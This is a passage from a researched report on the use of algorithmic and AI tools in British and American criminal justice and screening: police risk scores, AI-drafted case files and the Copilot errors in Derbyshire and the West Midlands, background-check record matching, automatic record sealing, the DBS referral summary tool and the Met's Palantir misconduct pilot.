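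Other British forces have scored individuals. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of software in the justice system, describes a West Yorkshire tool that used crimes, arrests, intelligence and drug use to rate people's likelihood of reoffending as low, medium or high. Avon and Somerset Police gave offenders a score from 0 to 100 that combined the likelihood of reoffending with the harm it would cause. Kent Police instead scored investigations into minor assaults or public order offences by how likely they were to succeed, and used the score to decide whether to continue. Some of the tools listed in the survey may no longer be in use. The survey found no algorithm advising the Crown Prosecution Service on whom to charge.

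Most of these scores affect how closely the police watch someone and, unlike HART's, none decides access to diversion. Officers may also ignore them. West Midlands Police scored offenders on the recency, frequency and severity of their offending, and on drugs and police intelligence. No constable or sergeant interviewed for the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *RFSDi IOM Evaluation Report* (2023) found the score useful. Inspectors were more positive, partly because they had helped to develop the system.

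### How language models enter a case file

Unlike a risk score, a language model can change how the evidence in a case reads. It can turn an interview transcript into a witness statement, or body camera audio into an officer's report. It can also condense the evidence into the summary that a prosecutor uses to decide on a charge, or turn an officer's brief notes into a decision log, which records what the officer decided and why.

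The next reader of each of these documents may rely on it without seeing the original evidence. A prosecutor who has a summary and a signed statement, for example, may not watch an hour of footage. A fault in the draft can therefore change a decision even if the original evidence is intact.

Suppose a witness to the bar fight tells an officer, "It looked like him, but I was across the road." A language model summarizing the statement might invent a detail, such as the witness standing a few metres away. It might leave out the distance and the doubt, so that the statement reads "It was him." If the officer asks for a summary that makes the best case for charging the man, every sentence in it could be true, but a prosecutor would mistake a hesitant identification for a firm one. A request for reasons to drop the case could mislead the prosecutor the other way, and the victim might never learn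 why nobody was charged.

Some of these faults are harder to find than others. A reviewer can catch an invention by checking each sentence of the draft against its source. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the source and notice what the draft lacks. Slanted prompting may be impossible to detect without a record of what the officer asked for.

In one well-known error, an AI-drafted report in Utah said that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. A person caught the mistake before the report was submitted, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). That error was too absurd to miss, but if the software had turned "I didn't hit him" into "I did hit him", the report would have looked normal.

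Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, writes police reports from camera audio, and officers must check and approve them. There is only weak evidence that it saves time, which is its main attraction. In a randomised trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) found that officers using Draft One did not write reports measurably faster.

Proper checking also reduces any time saved. In Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne argues that someone has to compare a draft with the underlying evidence, not just read it and find it reasonable. He also warns that asking a chatbot how it reached an answer does not produce a reliable record, because the explanation may be generated text too. If a chatbot writes the justification in a decision log, the log may contain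 good reasons that the officer never had, and anyone who later reviews the decision will be assessing the wrong reasons.

### Derbyshire and the West Midlands

In 2025 West Midlands Police prepared a case for banning supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa that November. Its material described disorder at an earlier match, but Microsoft's Copilot had invented that match. The error contributed to Chief Constable Craig Guildford's early retirement in January 2026. No one got a criminal record from it, but it showed that a police force could miss an invented event and use it to support a decision affecting thousands of people.

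A Derbyshire Constabulary officer is under criminal investigation for allegedly perverting the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in several cases. The force removed the officer from frontline duties, and the Crown Prosecution Service contacted defence teams and courts about cases that might be affected, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026).

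By August 2026 the allegations had become more specific. The detective had allegedly told a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions were under review, and nobody had been charged over the paperwork. If the allegations are true, the main fault was the detective's instructions, and a perfectly accurate language model might not have prevented it. The review may also be hard on the victims, even where other evidence supports the conviction.

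The second investigation concerns alleged gross misconduct by a senior detective. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, began it in August 2026 after the force referred the case. It covers May 2025 to June 2026. The detective allegedly used Copilot to form policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive information about cases into it. As of 23 October 2026, there had been no finding.

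Derbyshire approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but prohibited officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. Most of a case file is data of this kind, so the rule allowed little use of Copilot on real cases. Such a rule may protect privacy in principle but leave officers to decide for themselves what they can safely summarise.

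### Police.AI's intervention

In June 2026 Alex Murray, who heads the national centre for AI in policing, Police.AI, said he had told several forces to stop using AI for court statements and some other criminal justice work. The forces had begun using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that he thinks such tools need to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". He knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse.

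Murray also said that every force had a policy telling officers to check everything Copilot produces. Such policies had not prevented the West Midlands error, and forces would find it hard to prove that a tool meets his standard of accuracy. Urwin could measure HART's errors because each forecast could be checked against an outcome two years later, but a witness statement has no such outcome. To measure how often drafts are wrong, a force would have to compare a large sample with the recordings they were based on, and look for omissions as well as invented details.

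Murray still supports police using AI to search CCTV, sort through large amounts of digital evidence and reduce officers' exposure to images of child abuse. Police.AI is also developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. It hopes they will speed up charging decisions, which would shorten the wait for suspects as well as victims.

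A faulty draft can also cause harm in a case that never reaches a prosecutor. If the police drop an allegation, a defence lawyer is unlikely to compare the report with the recording, and the AI-drafted version may be the only information the force has when the suspect later needs an enhanced certificate.

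## Background checks and automatic record sealing

An English school gets its certificate from a public body that searches police databases, while private employers in the United States often buy a report from a screening company. The company's software usually matches the applicant to court records by name and date of birth rather than by fingerprints, and it may also apply the employer's hiring rules. Some states now use software to find old records and seal them without anyone having to apply. Both uses rely on court data that was not designed to identify people reliably.

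### How a company assembles a report

Screening companies either buy court records in bulk, from courts or other data companies, or search a court's own system when a client orders a background check. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) points out that police identify the people they arrest by fingerprints but courts typically do not, which makes it hard to link a court case to the right person.

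The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes how the company RentGrow produced reports on people applying to rent a home. RentGrow took the details on the application and added past addresses and missing middle names from a LexisNexis database called Accurint. It sent all this to other companies, which searched for matching criminal and eviction records. RentGrow then merged their results and compared them with the landlord's criteria. The report stated whether the applicant met the criteria, met them conditionally or did not meet them.

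Employers can set rules of the same kind, such as rejecting anyone with a theft conviction from the past seven years. The rejection is AI-influenced if a recruiter reads the report before deciding, and solely automated if the hiring system rejects everyone who fails the rule. In both cases, the rule applies to whatever records the matching software has attached to the applicant, which can include another person's records.

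### A common name and a shared birthday

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20,000 American men are named James Miller and their dates of birth are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,250 days. A James Miller who applies for a job shares his date of birth with an average of 1.1 of the others. If a quarter of them have a court record, there is a 24% chance that at least one man with a record has the same name and date of birth as the applicant. Under the same assumptions, the chance is about one in 3,650 for an applicant who shares his name with only 20 other men.

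Incomplete court files make false matches much more likely. If a court gives only the year of birth, about 400 James Millers will match the applicant, and 100 of them will have a record. A middle name or an old address can narrow the matches, which is why RentGrow used the Accurint data. But the complaint alleges that RentGrow did not mention Accurint to applicants who asked to see their files. An applicant matched through somebody else's middle name could therefore see the false record without learning what had caused it.

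RealPage, another tenant screening company, agreed to pay $3 million to settle federal charges that it had matched applicants to criminal records using "broad criteria" and had no procedures to check whether the results were accurate, according to Legal Newsline.

### A dismissed charge with no outcome

A report can also mislead when it concerns the right person. In another invented case, the police arrest a woman for shoplifting in March. A screening company copies the county's court records in June, while the charge is still open. The court dismisses the charge in September, and in October she applies for a job as a cashier. If the company searches its June copy, the report will show a theft charge with no outcome, and an employer that turns away people with open theft charges will reject her.

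A fresh search of the state's records might show an arrest without its outcome, because arrests usually reach the records sooner. In Texas, police have 7 days to report an arrest and courts have 35 days to report an outcome. *The Criminal Justice Information System* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2026) found that 91% of arrests and 80% of court outcomes arrived on time in the year to August 2025.

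Texas also had about 700,000 prosecution and court records that it could not match to an arrest, and 79% of them were more than ten years old. The state keeps them in a separate file until somebody can match them. This keeps the state from attaching an outcome to the wrong person, but it leaves some arrests on file without an outcome. The Department of Public Safety says the unmatched records make up only 2% of all outcomes, and the auditors found the rest of the data mostly complete and accurate.

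Some employers and licensing bodies use FBI checks, which do rely on fingerprints. But the FBI's copies of state records are often less complete than the originals, according to Goggins and DeBacco. The FBI maintains 27% of the 104 million records available through the national index, and the states maintain the rest. Under *Responsibility for accuracy, completeness, currency, and integrity*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies should submit an outcome within 120 days. In 2022, state repositories received nearly 13.4 million outcomes, and 31 states passed on 6.3 million to the FBI. Part of the difference is deliberate, because some states keep the outcomes of later arrests themselves and supply them on request.

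In ten states, more than half of the arrests that the FBI reported had no recorded outcome, according to *Faulty FBI Background Checks for Employment*, an older brief from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. The group estimated that faulty FBI records harmed the job prospects of 600,000 workers a year.

### Commercial reports against official records

Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The Problem with Criminal Records*, measured how often commercial checks are wrong. They obtained the official records of 101 people in New Jersey, where the state had used fingerprints to link the records to each person. They then ordered a report on each person from a federally regulated company and looked up the same people with an unregulated provider of the kind that runs "people search" websites.

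| Type of check | People with at least one false positive | People with at least one false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated | 60% | 90% |
| Unregulated | 50% | 92% |

One participant had two drug convictions from decades earlier. He had once used an alias similar to one used by a man with a long record, so checks linked him to that man's charges, including attempted murder. Stewart told Maryland Today, in *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out*, that this helped explain why the participant had always struggled to find a decent job.

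Everyone in the sample had a criminal record, so the study cannot show how often background checks report a record for someone who has none. The sample is also small, and someone whose check shows one wrong minor charge counts the same in the headline figures as someone whose check shows a stranger's entire history. But the study was done in New Jersey, whose official records are a better benchmark than most because they include an outcome for 91% of the state's arrests, and for 96% of those from the past five years.

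Some of the omissions may have been lawful, since regulated companies cannot report certain charges after seven years. But unregulated providers, which are not bound by that rule, missed charges for about as many people, so poor matching is probably the main cause. Employers who buy these reports to protect customers or staff may get less protection than they expect.

A larger dataset, which probably includes many of the same people, gives similar results. Lageson (2022), in *Multi-level Analyses of Accuracy and Error in Digital Criminal Record Data*, traced the records of 178 people in New Jersey and Minnesota. Their official records contained 4,874 events, such as arrests and charges. Commercial databases and websites listed 3,368 events that were not in the official records, or about 19 per person. Lageson considers these erroneous or misleading and thinks mismatched bulk data is the likely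 cause.

### Accuracy, notice and disputes

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates American companies that sell reports for decisions about jobs, housing and credit. They must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so a company can issue a false report without breaking the law if its procedures were reasonable.

Before an employer rejects someone because of a report, it must give that person a copy and a reasonable time to respond. The Act does not specify how long. If the applicant disputes the report, the screening company must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days.

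Companies that only resell other companies' data follow a different procedure. They have five business days to find out whether they caused the error. If they did, they must correct it within 20 days of the complaint. If not, they must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the data, which must then investigate.

The Act does not require an employer to keep the job open during the dispute. An employer who waits five working days and then hires somebody else does so about three weeks before a 30-day investigation has to end, so the applicant may win the dispute and still not get the job.

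Some employers allegedly withdraw job offers without giving applicants time to respond to a background check. Romero (2026), in *Worker sues TaskUs over alleged eight-minute background check axe*, describes a class action filed that November against the outsourcing company TaskUs. The applicant had a written job offer when the screening company First Advantage finished his report on 5 September. At 3.43 pm on 7 September, First Advantage notified him that TaskUs might act on the report. TaskUs allegedly withdrew the offer eight minutes later.

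The applicant replied within seven minutes and offered more information about the report and his rehabilitation. According to the complaint, a TaskUs coordinator told him that managers had reviewed the report the previous week and decided against him. No court has ruled on these allegations. His mention of rehabilitation suggests that at least part of the record was accurate, but an applicant whose report contained someone else's record would have had the same eight minutes to object.

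People who already have jobs can also lose them quickly. In July 2026, a worker sued the screening company HR-Revolution over a report that allegedly listed the same charges twice. She was told to leave the same day, according to Romero's *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (2026).

Even a prompt dispute may fail if nobody investigates it properly. Tamia Cornelius, an Uber driver in Alaska, lost access to the app during the main tourist season because the data company SambaSafety falsely reported that she no longer had a valid driving licence. She disputed the error twice without success. A federal jury awarded her $680,000, according to her lawyers at the Consumer Justice Law Firm (2026). The same accuracy and dispute rules apply to reports about crimes.

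RentGrow allegedly dismissed categories of complaint as "invalid", including complaints that a report listed the same case more than once. In other cases it corrected the report and told the applicant that it had informed the property manager, when it had told the manager that nothing had changed. One applicant failed a landlord's criteria because of 15 charges, none of which matched that person. After a dispute, RentGrow removed all 15 and changed its result to an acceptance, which helps an applicant only if the home is still available.

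### Withdrawn guidance and continued enforcement

In January 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), one of the two federal agencies that enforce the Act, explained what "reasonable procedures" meant for criminal records. *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024) said that companies needed procedures to keep out duplicate entries and sealed records and to include the outcomes of cases. In a 2021 opinion, the CFPB had already warned companies not to match people by first and last name alone.

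The CFPB withdrew both opinions in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. *Regulatory Reversal*, by the law firm Hudson Cook, explains that both opinions interpreted the Act's accuracy duty. That duty remains in force, and applicants can still sue over it, but they can no longer cite the opinions as the agency's current view.

The other agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), still treats duplicate entries as a violation. In July 2026 the FTC announced that RentGrow would pay $2.25 million to settle the allegations against it. The settlement, which a federal court has since approved, also requires the company to have procedures that prevent duplicates, according to GRC Report's *RentGrow to Pay $2.25 Million to Resolve Tenant Screening Allegations*.

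The case concerned tenants, but the same duty covers reports for employers. However, a settlement binds only one company, whereas the CFPB's opinions addressed the whole industry. Enforcement is also slow. The complaint alleges that RentGrow had received disputes about inaccurate and misleading records since at least 2018 and changed its procedures only after the FTC began to investigate.

### Few people apply to clear a record

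Disputes can remove false entries, but someone with a real, old conviction needs the state to seal or expunge it. Traditionally, this meant petitioning a court, which few people do. In Michigan, Prescott and Starr found that only 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying.

Judges could refuse a petition, but the figure was low mainly because people did not apply. In *The Case for Expunging Criminal Records*, a newspaper article about their research, Prescott and Starr report that more than 90% of eligible people never did. Each year at the time, Michigan granted about 2,500 expungements, while its courts produced, by their estimate, hundreds of thousands of convictions.

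Take-up is also low in other states. The Paper Prisons Initiative, a research project led by the law professor Colleen Chien, estimates that take-up for eligible convictions is below 1% in New York, below 3% in Washington and about 13% in North Carolina. Its estimates that also include non-conviction records range from 1% in Missouri to about 22% in Iowa. The states' laws and data differ, so these figures are better evidence of low take-up in general than of differences between states.

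*America's Paper Prisons* (Chien, 2020) defines the "second chance gap" as the difference between the number of people eligible for relief and the number who get it. "Clean slate" laws try to close this gap by requiring the state to find and clear eligible records without a petition.

### Turning a sealing law into a program

Suppose a law seals a misdemeanor conviction after ten years without another conviction, provided that the person has paid any compensation owed to the victim. A judge reviewing a petition can look at the file and ask questions, but a program that processes millions of cases needs a database field for every condition of the law.

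The program first selects misdemeanor convictions that are more than ten years old. If a clerk recorded the offence but not how serious it was, the program cannot determine whether the conviction qualifies. It then has to find all of the person's other cases, including those from other counties, and check for later convictions. Finally, it checks whether the person still owes money. A court that keeps payment records on paper or in a separate system may not be able to supply this information.

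An automatic sealing program has to find a person's other cases, and it can mismatch records just as a commercial background check can. If it links cases too loosely, one James Miller's recent conviction can stop it from sealing another James Miller's old one. If it links them too strictly, it may miss the later conviction of a woman who changed her surname and seal a record that should have stayed visible under the law.

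Programmers must decide how to treat arrests with no recorded outcome. An arrest from six years ago with no outcome may or may not have led to a conviction. If the program treats it as a possible conviction, the person's older record will stay unsealed, but if the program ignores it, a record will occasionally be sealed by mistake. Goggins and DeBacco's figures for three states with clean slate laws show how often the question could arise.

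| State | Arrests with an outcome on file | Arrests from the past five years with an outcome | Felony charges with an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 82% | 79% | 87% |
| Pennsylvania | 77% | 73% | 21% |
| California | 63% | 53% | 31% |

Of the three, only Pennsylvania requires an outcome for every charge, so California's records may be even less complete than they look beside Pennsylvania's.

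Pennsylvania avoids part of the problem by starting from court files, which contain the outcomes, instead of the police database. Each month its court administration office sends a list of eligible cases to the State Police. The police have 30 days to report any case that is not eligible or does not match their own records, and a court then orders the rest sealed. This check can catch records that the program selected by mistake. But a mismatch in the police data can also block a correct sealing, and the check does not help eligible people whose cases the program left off the list.

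### Sealing too little and too much

Automatic sealing could make many mistakes and still help far more people than petitions do. Suppose 100,000 people in Michigan are eligible. At the rate that Prescott and Starr found, 6,500 of them would clear their records by petition within five years. An automatic program that could help only people whose case outcomes are on file could still reach about 82,000, if their records were as complete as the state average. Linking errors and unpaid debts would lower that number, but it would have to fall by more than 90% before petitions helped more people. However, sealing more records may not lead to more jobs, since the study of Pennsylvania's law found no average gain in employment.

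The program is more likely to miss some people than others. Chien warns that debts and what she calls "dirty data" can create "second second chance gaps", in which people who qualify for automatic relief do not receive it. Someone who is out of work because of a record may be unable to pay the debt that keeps the record visible.

She also points out that limiting relief to minor offences can favour white people among those with records, yet still narrow the racial gap in who has a record. In an invented example, 30% of Black adults and 15% of white adults have a record. A law clears 40% of the Black adults' records and 60% of the white adults', because a larger share of the white adults' offences were minor. That clears the records of 12% of all Black adults and 9% of all white adults, so the gap falls from 15 percentage points to 12.

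The two kinds of sealing error also have different consequences. If the program misses an eligible record, the person is no worse off and can usually still petition to have it sealed, although few people do. If it seals a record that should have stayed visible, an employer may hire someone it would have had good reason to reject. In 26 states, only state repository staff can see a sealed record, but the state can usually correct the mistake by unsealing it. An expungement may be harder to reverse where the state destroys the record.

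Twenty-six states track how many records they seal, but the totals do not show how many records were sealed or left unsealed by mistake. A state could measure both errors by having trained staff apply the law by hand to a random sample of sealed records and another of old records that the program left unsealed. Notifying people would help find other errors, because they know things about their own cases that the database may lack. Chien lists the lack of notice among the effects of automatic clearance that need more research. People who do not know that the state has sealed a conviction may keep disclosing it to employers, while those who wrongly assume that it is sealed may deny a conviction that then appears on a background check.

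Even a correct sealing order does not automatically reach every copy of a record. A screening company that bought a court's records before the order can keep reporting the conviction until it updates its database. The CFPB's 2024 opinion addressed this problem, but companies now have only the general accuracy duty to follow. If the old conviction appears on a report, the applicant has to find the sealing order and send it to the company, and the employer may not wait.

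## AI tools in barring and police discipline

Barring excludes a person from a whole field of work, because a barred person commits a crime by applying for regulated activity with the group that the bar covers. A mistake on a background check usually affects only one job application at a time. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps one list for work with children and another for work with vulnerable adults. According to its annual report, Disclosure and Barring Service (2026), the lists include almost 110,000 people, 6,431 of whom it added in the year to March 2026. DBS caseworkers now start most new referrals with an AI-written summary of the evidence. The Metropolitan Police has used software at an earlier stage, to search its own staff's data for unreported misconduct.

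### How the DBS decides to bar someone

A case can begin when an employer refers a worker. Employers in regulated activity must by law refer anyone they remove from that work because the person harmed, or might harm, a child or vulnerable adult. The duty still applies if the worker resigns first. The DBS can also open a case based on police information found during an enhanced check.

The Disclosure and Barring Service's *DBS referrals guide* sets out five stages. A caseworker first checks that the DBS has the power to act. This requires some evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm, and the person must have worked in regulated activity or might do so in future. The caseworker then collects evidence, such as witness statements, minutes of disciplinary hearings and police records. The DBS can demand documents from certain organisations but cannot investigate for itself, so it relies on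 what others have recorded. It decides whether the conduct happened on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), so an acquittal does not prevent a finding against the person.

The caseworker often then assesses the risk of future harm by grading factors in the person's background, thinking, emotions and behaviour as definite concerns, some concerns or no concerns. If a bar seems appropriate, the DBS sends a "minded to bar" letter with its findings and a copy of the information it relied on. The person has eight weeks to respond. If they don't, the DBS can bar them based on the information it already has. Before making a final decision, the DBS must consider whether a bar is proportionate and whether a reasonable member of the public would lose confidence in the system without one.

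In the year to March 2026, the DBS closed only 48.5% of its "minded to bar" cases within nine months. Many of the people in these cases had already lost the job that led to the referral.

Certain convictions and cautions trigger automatic barring, where "automatic" refers to the law, not to software. For some offences, the DBS must add the person to a barred list, even if they have never worked in regulated activity, and they have no right to respond first or to appeal. For others, the DBS tells the person that it intends to bar them, and must do so if it does not receive a response within eight weeks. In both groups, the DBS will not consider an argument that the offence never happened, so someone who accepted a caution just to leave the police station would have to get the caution itself removed.

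Anyone else on the lists can seek permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal in England and Wales or the Care Tribunal in Northern Ireland. They must show that the decision contained a mistake of fact or law. Of the 260 appeals that ended in the year to March 2026, 152 left the bar in place. The DBS removed 70 people after new information emerged and 26 because it could not defend its original decision. Another 12 came off a list after a full hearing.

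These figures are weak evidence about the thousands who never appealed, but they show that barring files contained errors and gaps before any AI summarised them. In *AA v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2025), the Upper Tribunal found that a bar rested on mistakes of fact and sent the case back for a new decision. The tribunal can also hear the worker in person. In *CD v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2025), it heard from a worker who said she had acted in self-defence. It then assessed the evidence for itself and decided that the bar was proportionate.

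### An AI summary at the first assessment

In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. Caseworkers use the tool at triage, their first look at a case, for every referral that arrives through the online portal, which receives more than 80% of referrals.

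The tool uses three existing AI models. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B writes captions for the images in the referral. Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tool can then find the passages closest in meaning to a question, such as what the employer accuses the worker of doing. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B writes the summary from those passages. The caseworker gets a PDF in which each point cites its source document.

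OpenAI does not see the referrals. Anyone can download and run GPT OSS 120B, and the DBS runs all three models on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. According to the record, none of the data is used to train the models either.

Caseworkers still make all the decisions, so a triage decision is AI-influenced rather than solely automated. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three or four per person each working day. That gives them at most about two hours per case, which is enough to read a 60-page file carefully but perhaps not one of several hundred pages.

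The DBS requires caseworkers to review the source material as well as the AI summary, so Illingworth goes too far in arguing that putting a summary on top of a safeguarding file treats the work as not worth a person's time. However, the DBS lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk. Its remedies are training, guidance, mandatory reading, management oversight and quality checks. These work only if busy people keep reading source material that they are tempted to skip when they have a summary, and automation bias makes that harder to count on.

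### A false statement and a missing page

In a hypothetical case, a care home dismisses a worker after a resident is hurt in a fall and refers her to the DBS with an 80-page file. On page 12, a colleague writes that the worker may have pushed the resident. On page 61, a rota shows that the worker had gone home before the fall.

Suppose the summary falsely states that the worker admitted pushing the resident, and cites page 12. The tool's grounding check, which tests whether the retrieved passages support the summary, should catch this sentence because none of the passages mentions an admission. A second automated check tests whether the text follows logically from the evidence. If both checks miss the error, a caseworker who opens the cited document will find a colleague's suspicion there and no admission.

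If the search misses the rota, the summary can correctly report the colleague's suspicion and cite page 12 but leave out page 61. Both automated checks can pass this summary, because everything in it agrees with the passages that the search retrieved. As Illingworth points out, neither check tests whether the search found the right passages. Following the citation only confirms that the summary is right about page 12, so somebody has to read the rest of the file to find the rota.

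An inaccurate image caption can go undetected in a similar way. If the captioning model labels a bruise as a shadow, a summary that repeats the caption will match its source text, and a caseworker would have to look at the photograph to notice the error.

False statements and omissions can each harm either the worker or the people she cares for. A weak case could go forward because of a false statement that the worker had admitted the allegation. A false statement that the resident had withdrawn the complaint could close a strong case. Leaving out the rota harms the worker. If page 61 had instead held a complaint from a second resident, leaving it out could let a dangerous worker move to another care home.

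The worker has a better chance than the residents of getting a mistake corrected. Before the DBS can bar her, it must send her its findings and give her eight weeks to reply, and she will probably remember that she was not there. She may struggle to prove it, because she no longer works at the home and the DBS sends only the information it relied on, which might leave out a page nobody noticed. But if the DBS wrongly closes the case at triage, it tells the worker it is taking no further action, and she has no reason to object. The residents may never know there was a case. The DBS can look at the old file again if somebody makes another referral, but by then the worker may have hurt someone else.

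The DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of no more than 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. A test of that size would reveal a frequent fault but could easily miss a rarer one. If the tool left out a decisive page in one case in 100, there would be about a 24% chance that it made no such omission in 140 cases. At 1,200 cases a month, the same fault would affect about 12 of them.

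According to Illingworth, nobody has published a figure for the accuracy of the summaries. The annual report gives a "barring quality rate" of 99.94%, but this is the share of closed cases not later found to have the wrong outcome. It covers cases closed over three years, when the summary tool was at most on trial, and it misses undiscovered mistakes. The same report rates the risk of failing to manage new technologies, including AI, as red. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) similarly criticises a lack of transparency about benchmarking in asylum casework.

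The DBS could measure omissions by comparing a sample of summaries with the complete files. The sample would need to include many long files, because the search can miss more in them.

### The Metropolitan Police searches its own data

The DBS relies on information that employers, the police and others send it, and employers often wait for a complaint. London's Metropolitan Police decided to look for misconduct without waiting for one. After an undercover BBC *Panorama* programme about its officers in 2025, the force hired the American data company Palantir for a three-month pilot, which it later extended. Palantir's Foundry software combined staff data that the force had kept in separate systems. In a letter to London's deputy mayor, *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, the deputy commissioner says that the force had tried to do this several times before and failed (Jukes, 2026).

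The software looks for patterns such as persistent absence, unusual overtime or repeated misuse of computer systems. It can also combine records, for instance to pick out someone who is rarely at work and has declared a second job. In one case, AI analysis of a work phone helped identify an inappropriate relationship between colleagues. Adshead (2026) reports in *Met Palantir pilot* that the pilot processes data on more than 50,000 people, including data about health and criminal offences.

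In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced the results of a week of action based on the pilot and other technology.

| Suspected misconduct | Action taken |
|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime, including fraud and sexual assault | 2 officers arrested; 2 suspended and under investigation for gross misconduct |
| Abuse of the shift-rostering system for personal or financial gain | 98 officers under assessment for misconduct or gross misconduct; about 500 prevention notices |
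| Serious breaches of the hybrid working policy | 42 senior officers under assessment for misconduct |
| Failure to declare membership of the Freemasons | 12 officers under investigation for gross misconduct; 30 prevention notices |

Feldman's *Met could expand Palantir AI use* reported that hundreds of officers were facing dismissal. The Met's figures do not support this. At most 156 officers were under arrest, investigation or assessment, and the others had received prevention notices.

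Jukes adds that the pilot found 7,000 anomalies that "may indicate error or manipulation". One officer could account for many of them, so dividing the number of investigations by 7,000 would not give an accuracy rate. The published figures do not show how many anomalies had an innocent explanation.

At least one case led to a dismissal. Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe* reports that James Deller, who led the force's volunteer officers, had used his police phone to photograph intimate images that a woman had sent to his personal phone. The images were set to disappear after one viewing. Investigators had direct evidence of what he had done from his police phone.

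Attendance and overtime data are harder to interpret. An officer might claim 40 hours of overtime in a month when she hardly enters a police building. The software could flag her for fraud, but her sergeant would know that she had spent the month guarding a prisoner in hospital. The flag could lead to a misconduct case against her if nobody asks the sergeant first.

An officer can also lose the job through vetting. Under the Police Vetting Regulations 2025, dismissal is automatic if the force withdraws an officer's clearance or declines to renew it. The first officer the Met dismissed this way had four written warnings going back to 2015. In April, the Met was considering 84 more cases. It has not linked those cases to the pilot, but a software flag that led to a vetting review could also end in dismissal.

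### The force's case and the officers' objections

The Met argues that it can now spot warning signs early enough to support a struggling officer or stop misconduct before it gets worse. It also expects to treat officers more consistently. Commissioner Mark Rowley says the force used to rely mainly on complaints from colleagues and the public. This is a serious argument, because colleagues may be afraid to report a senior officer, and a victim may not expect the police to believe a complaint against an officer. The force says the software supports professional judgement and does not replace it.

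The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, says it knew that the force was upgrading its monitoring software but not that the upgrade involved Palantir's AI. In its *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers*, the federation objects that round-the-clock location tracking could follow officers on rest days and at home, threatening their right to a private life. It advises them to be "extremely cautious" about carrying work devices off duty. It also fears that managers will use the data to question overtime, sickness or performance without establishing the facts. According to Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*, the national Police Federation called the approach "automated suspicion" and warned that such tools could mistake an unsustainable workload for wrongdoing.

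The 30 notices about Freemasonry give this criticism some support. A notice is less serious than an investigation, but officers received these over membership that the Met itself described as "suspected but uncorroborated".

The force's data protection assessment, which Adshead examined, supports the complaint about privacy more strongly. In it, the force acknowledges that it was using personal data for purposes it had not originally specified and sharing more with Palantir than was strictly necessary. The force's data protection officer questioned whether all the data was relevant. The Met defends the pilot by saying that it already held the data lawfully. In mid-March, more than four months into the pilot, the core system was still not ready for testing, although data had been flowing into it throughout. These findings show that the force collected the data before it had settled which parts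 it needed, but not that the software flagged the wrong officers.

In May 2026 the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime blocked a separate Palantir contract, worth about £50 million over two years, which would have extended this kind of analysis to criminal investigations and other police work. The federation welcomed the decision, but the office's stated reason was a breach of procurement rules, which the Met disputes, rather than the treatment of officers. In June the office extended the misconduct pilot by 12 months while the force looks for a long-term supplier, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026).

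Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, confirmed to a London Assembly committee on 2 December that the pilot was still running. Anna Cardoso of the human rights group Liberty told the same committee that freedom of information requests reveal too little about how the police use AI (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*). All 43 forces in England and Wales signed up in 2023 to the transparency standard under which the DBS published its record, but she said very few were following it.

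## What human reviewers catch and miss

The DBS and the Metropolitan Police both defend their software by saying that people still make the decisions. That defence depends on those people noticing when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly with people checking face matches, or setting bail or sentences with a risk score. In these experiments, people missed many errors and also rejected many correct results.

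### Four jobs for a reviewer

A reviewer can catch errors, such as a camera system misidentifying a wallet as a phone. They can also consider context that the software lacks, such as a neurological disorder that explains why a passenger wore a seatbelt incorrectly. An official who signs a decision takes responsibility for it and may have to explain it to a court. A reviewer can also listen to the person affected, which many people want even if the result stays the same.

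Doing one of these jobs well does not show that a reviewer will do another well. The detective who phoned Robert Dillon heard him deny that he had ever been to Jacksonville Beach, but was still convinced he had the right man. Magistrates took responsibility for about 74,000 rail prosecutions without noticing that the procedure did not cover those cases. Officials in Queensland judged the photographs correctly but missed the doubled penalty points.

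### Checking a list of similar faces

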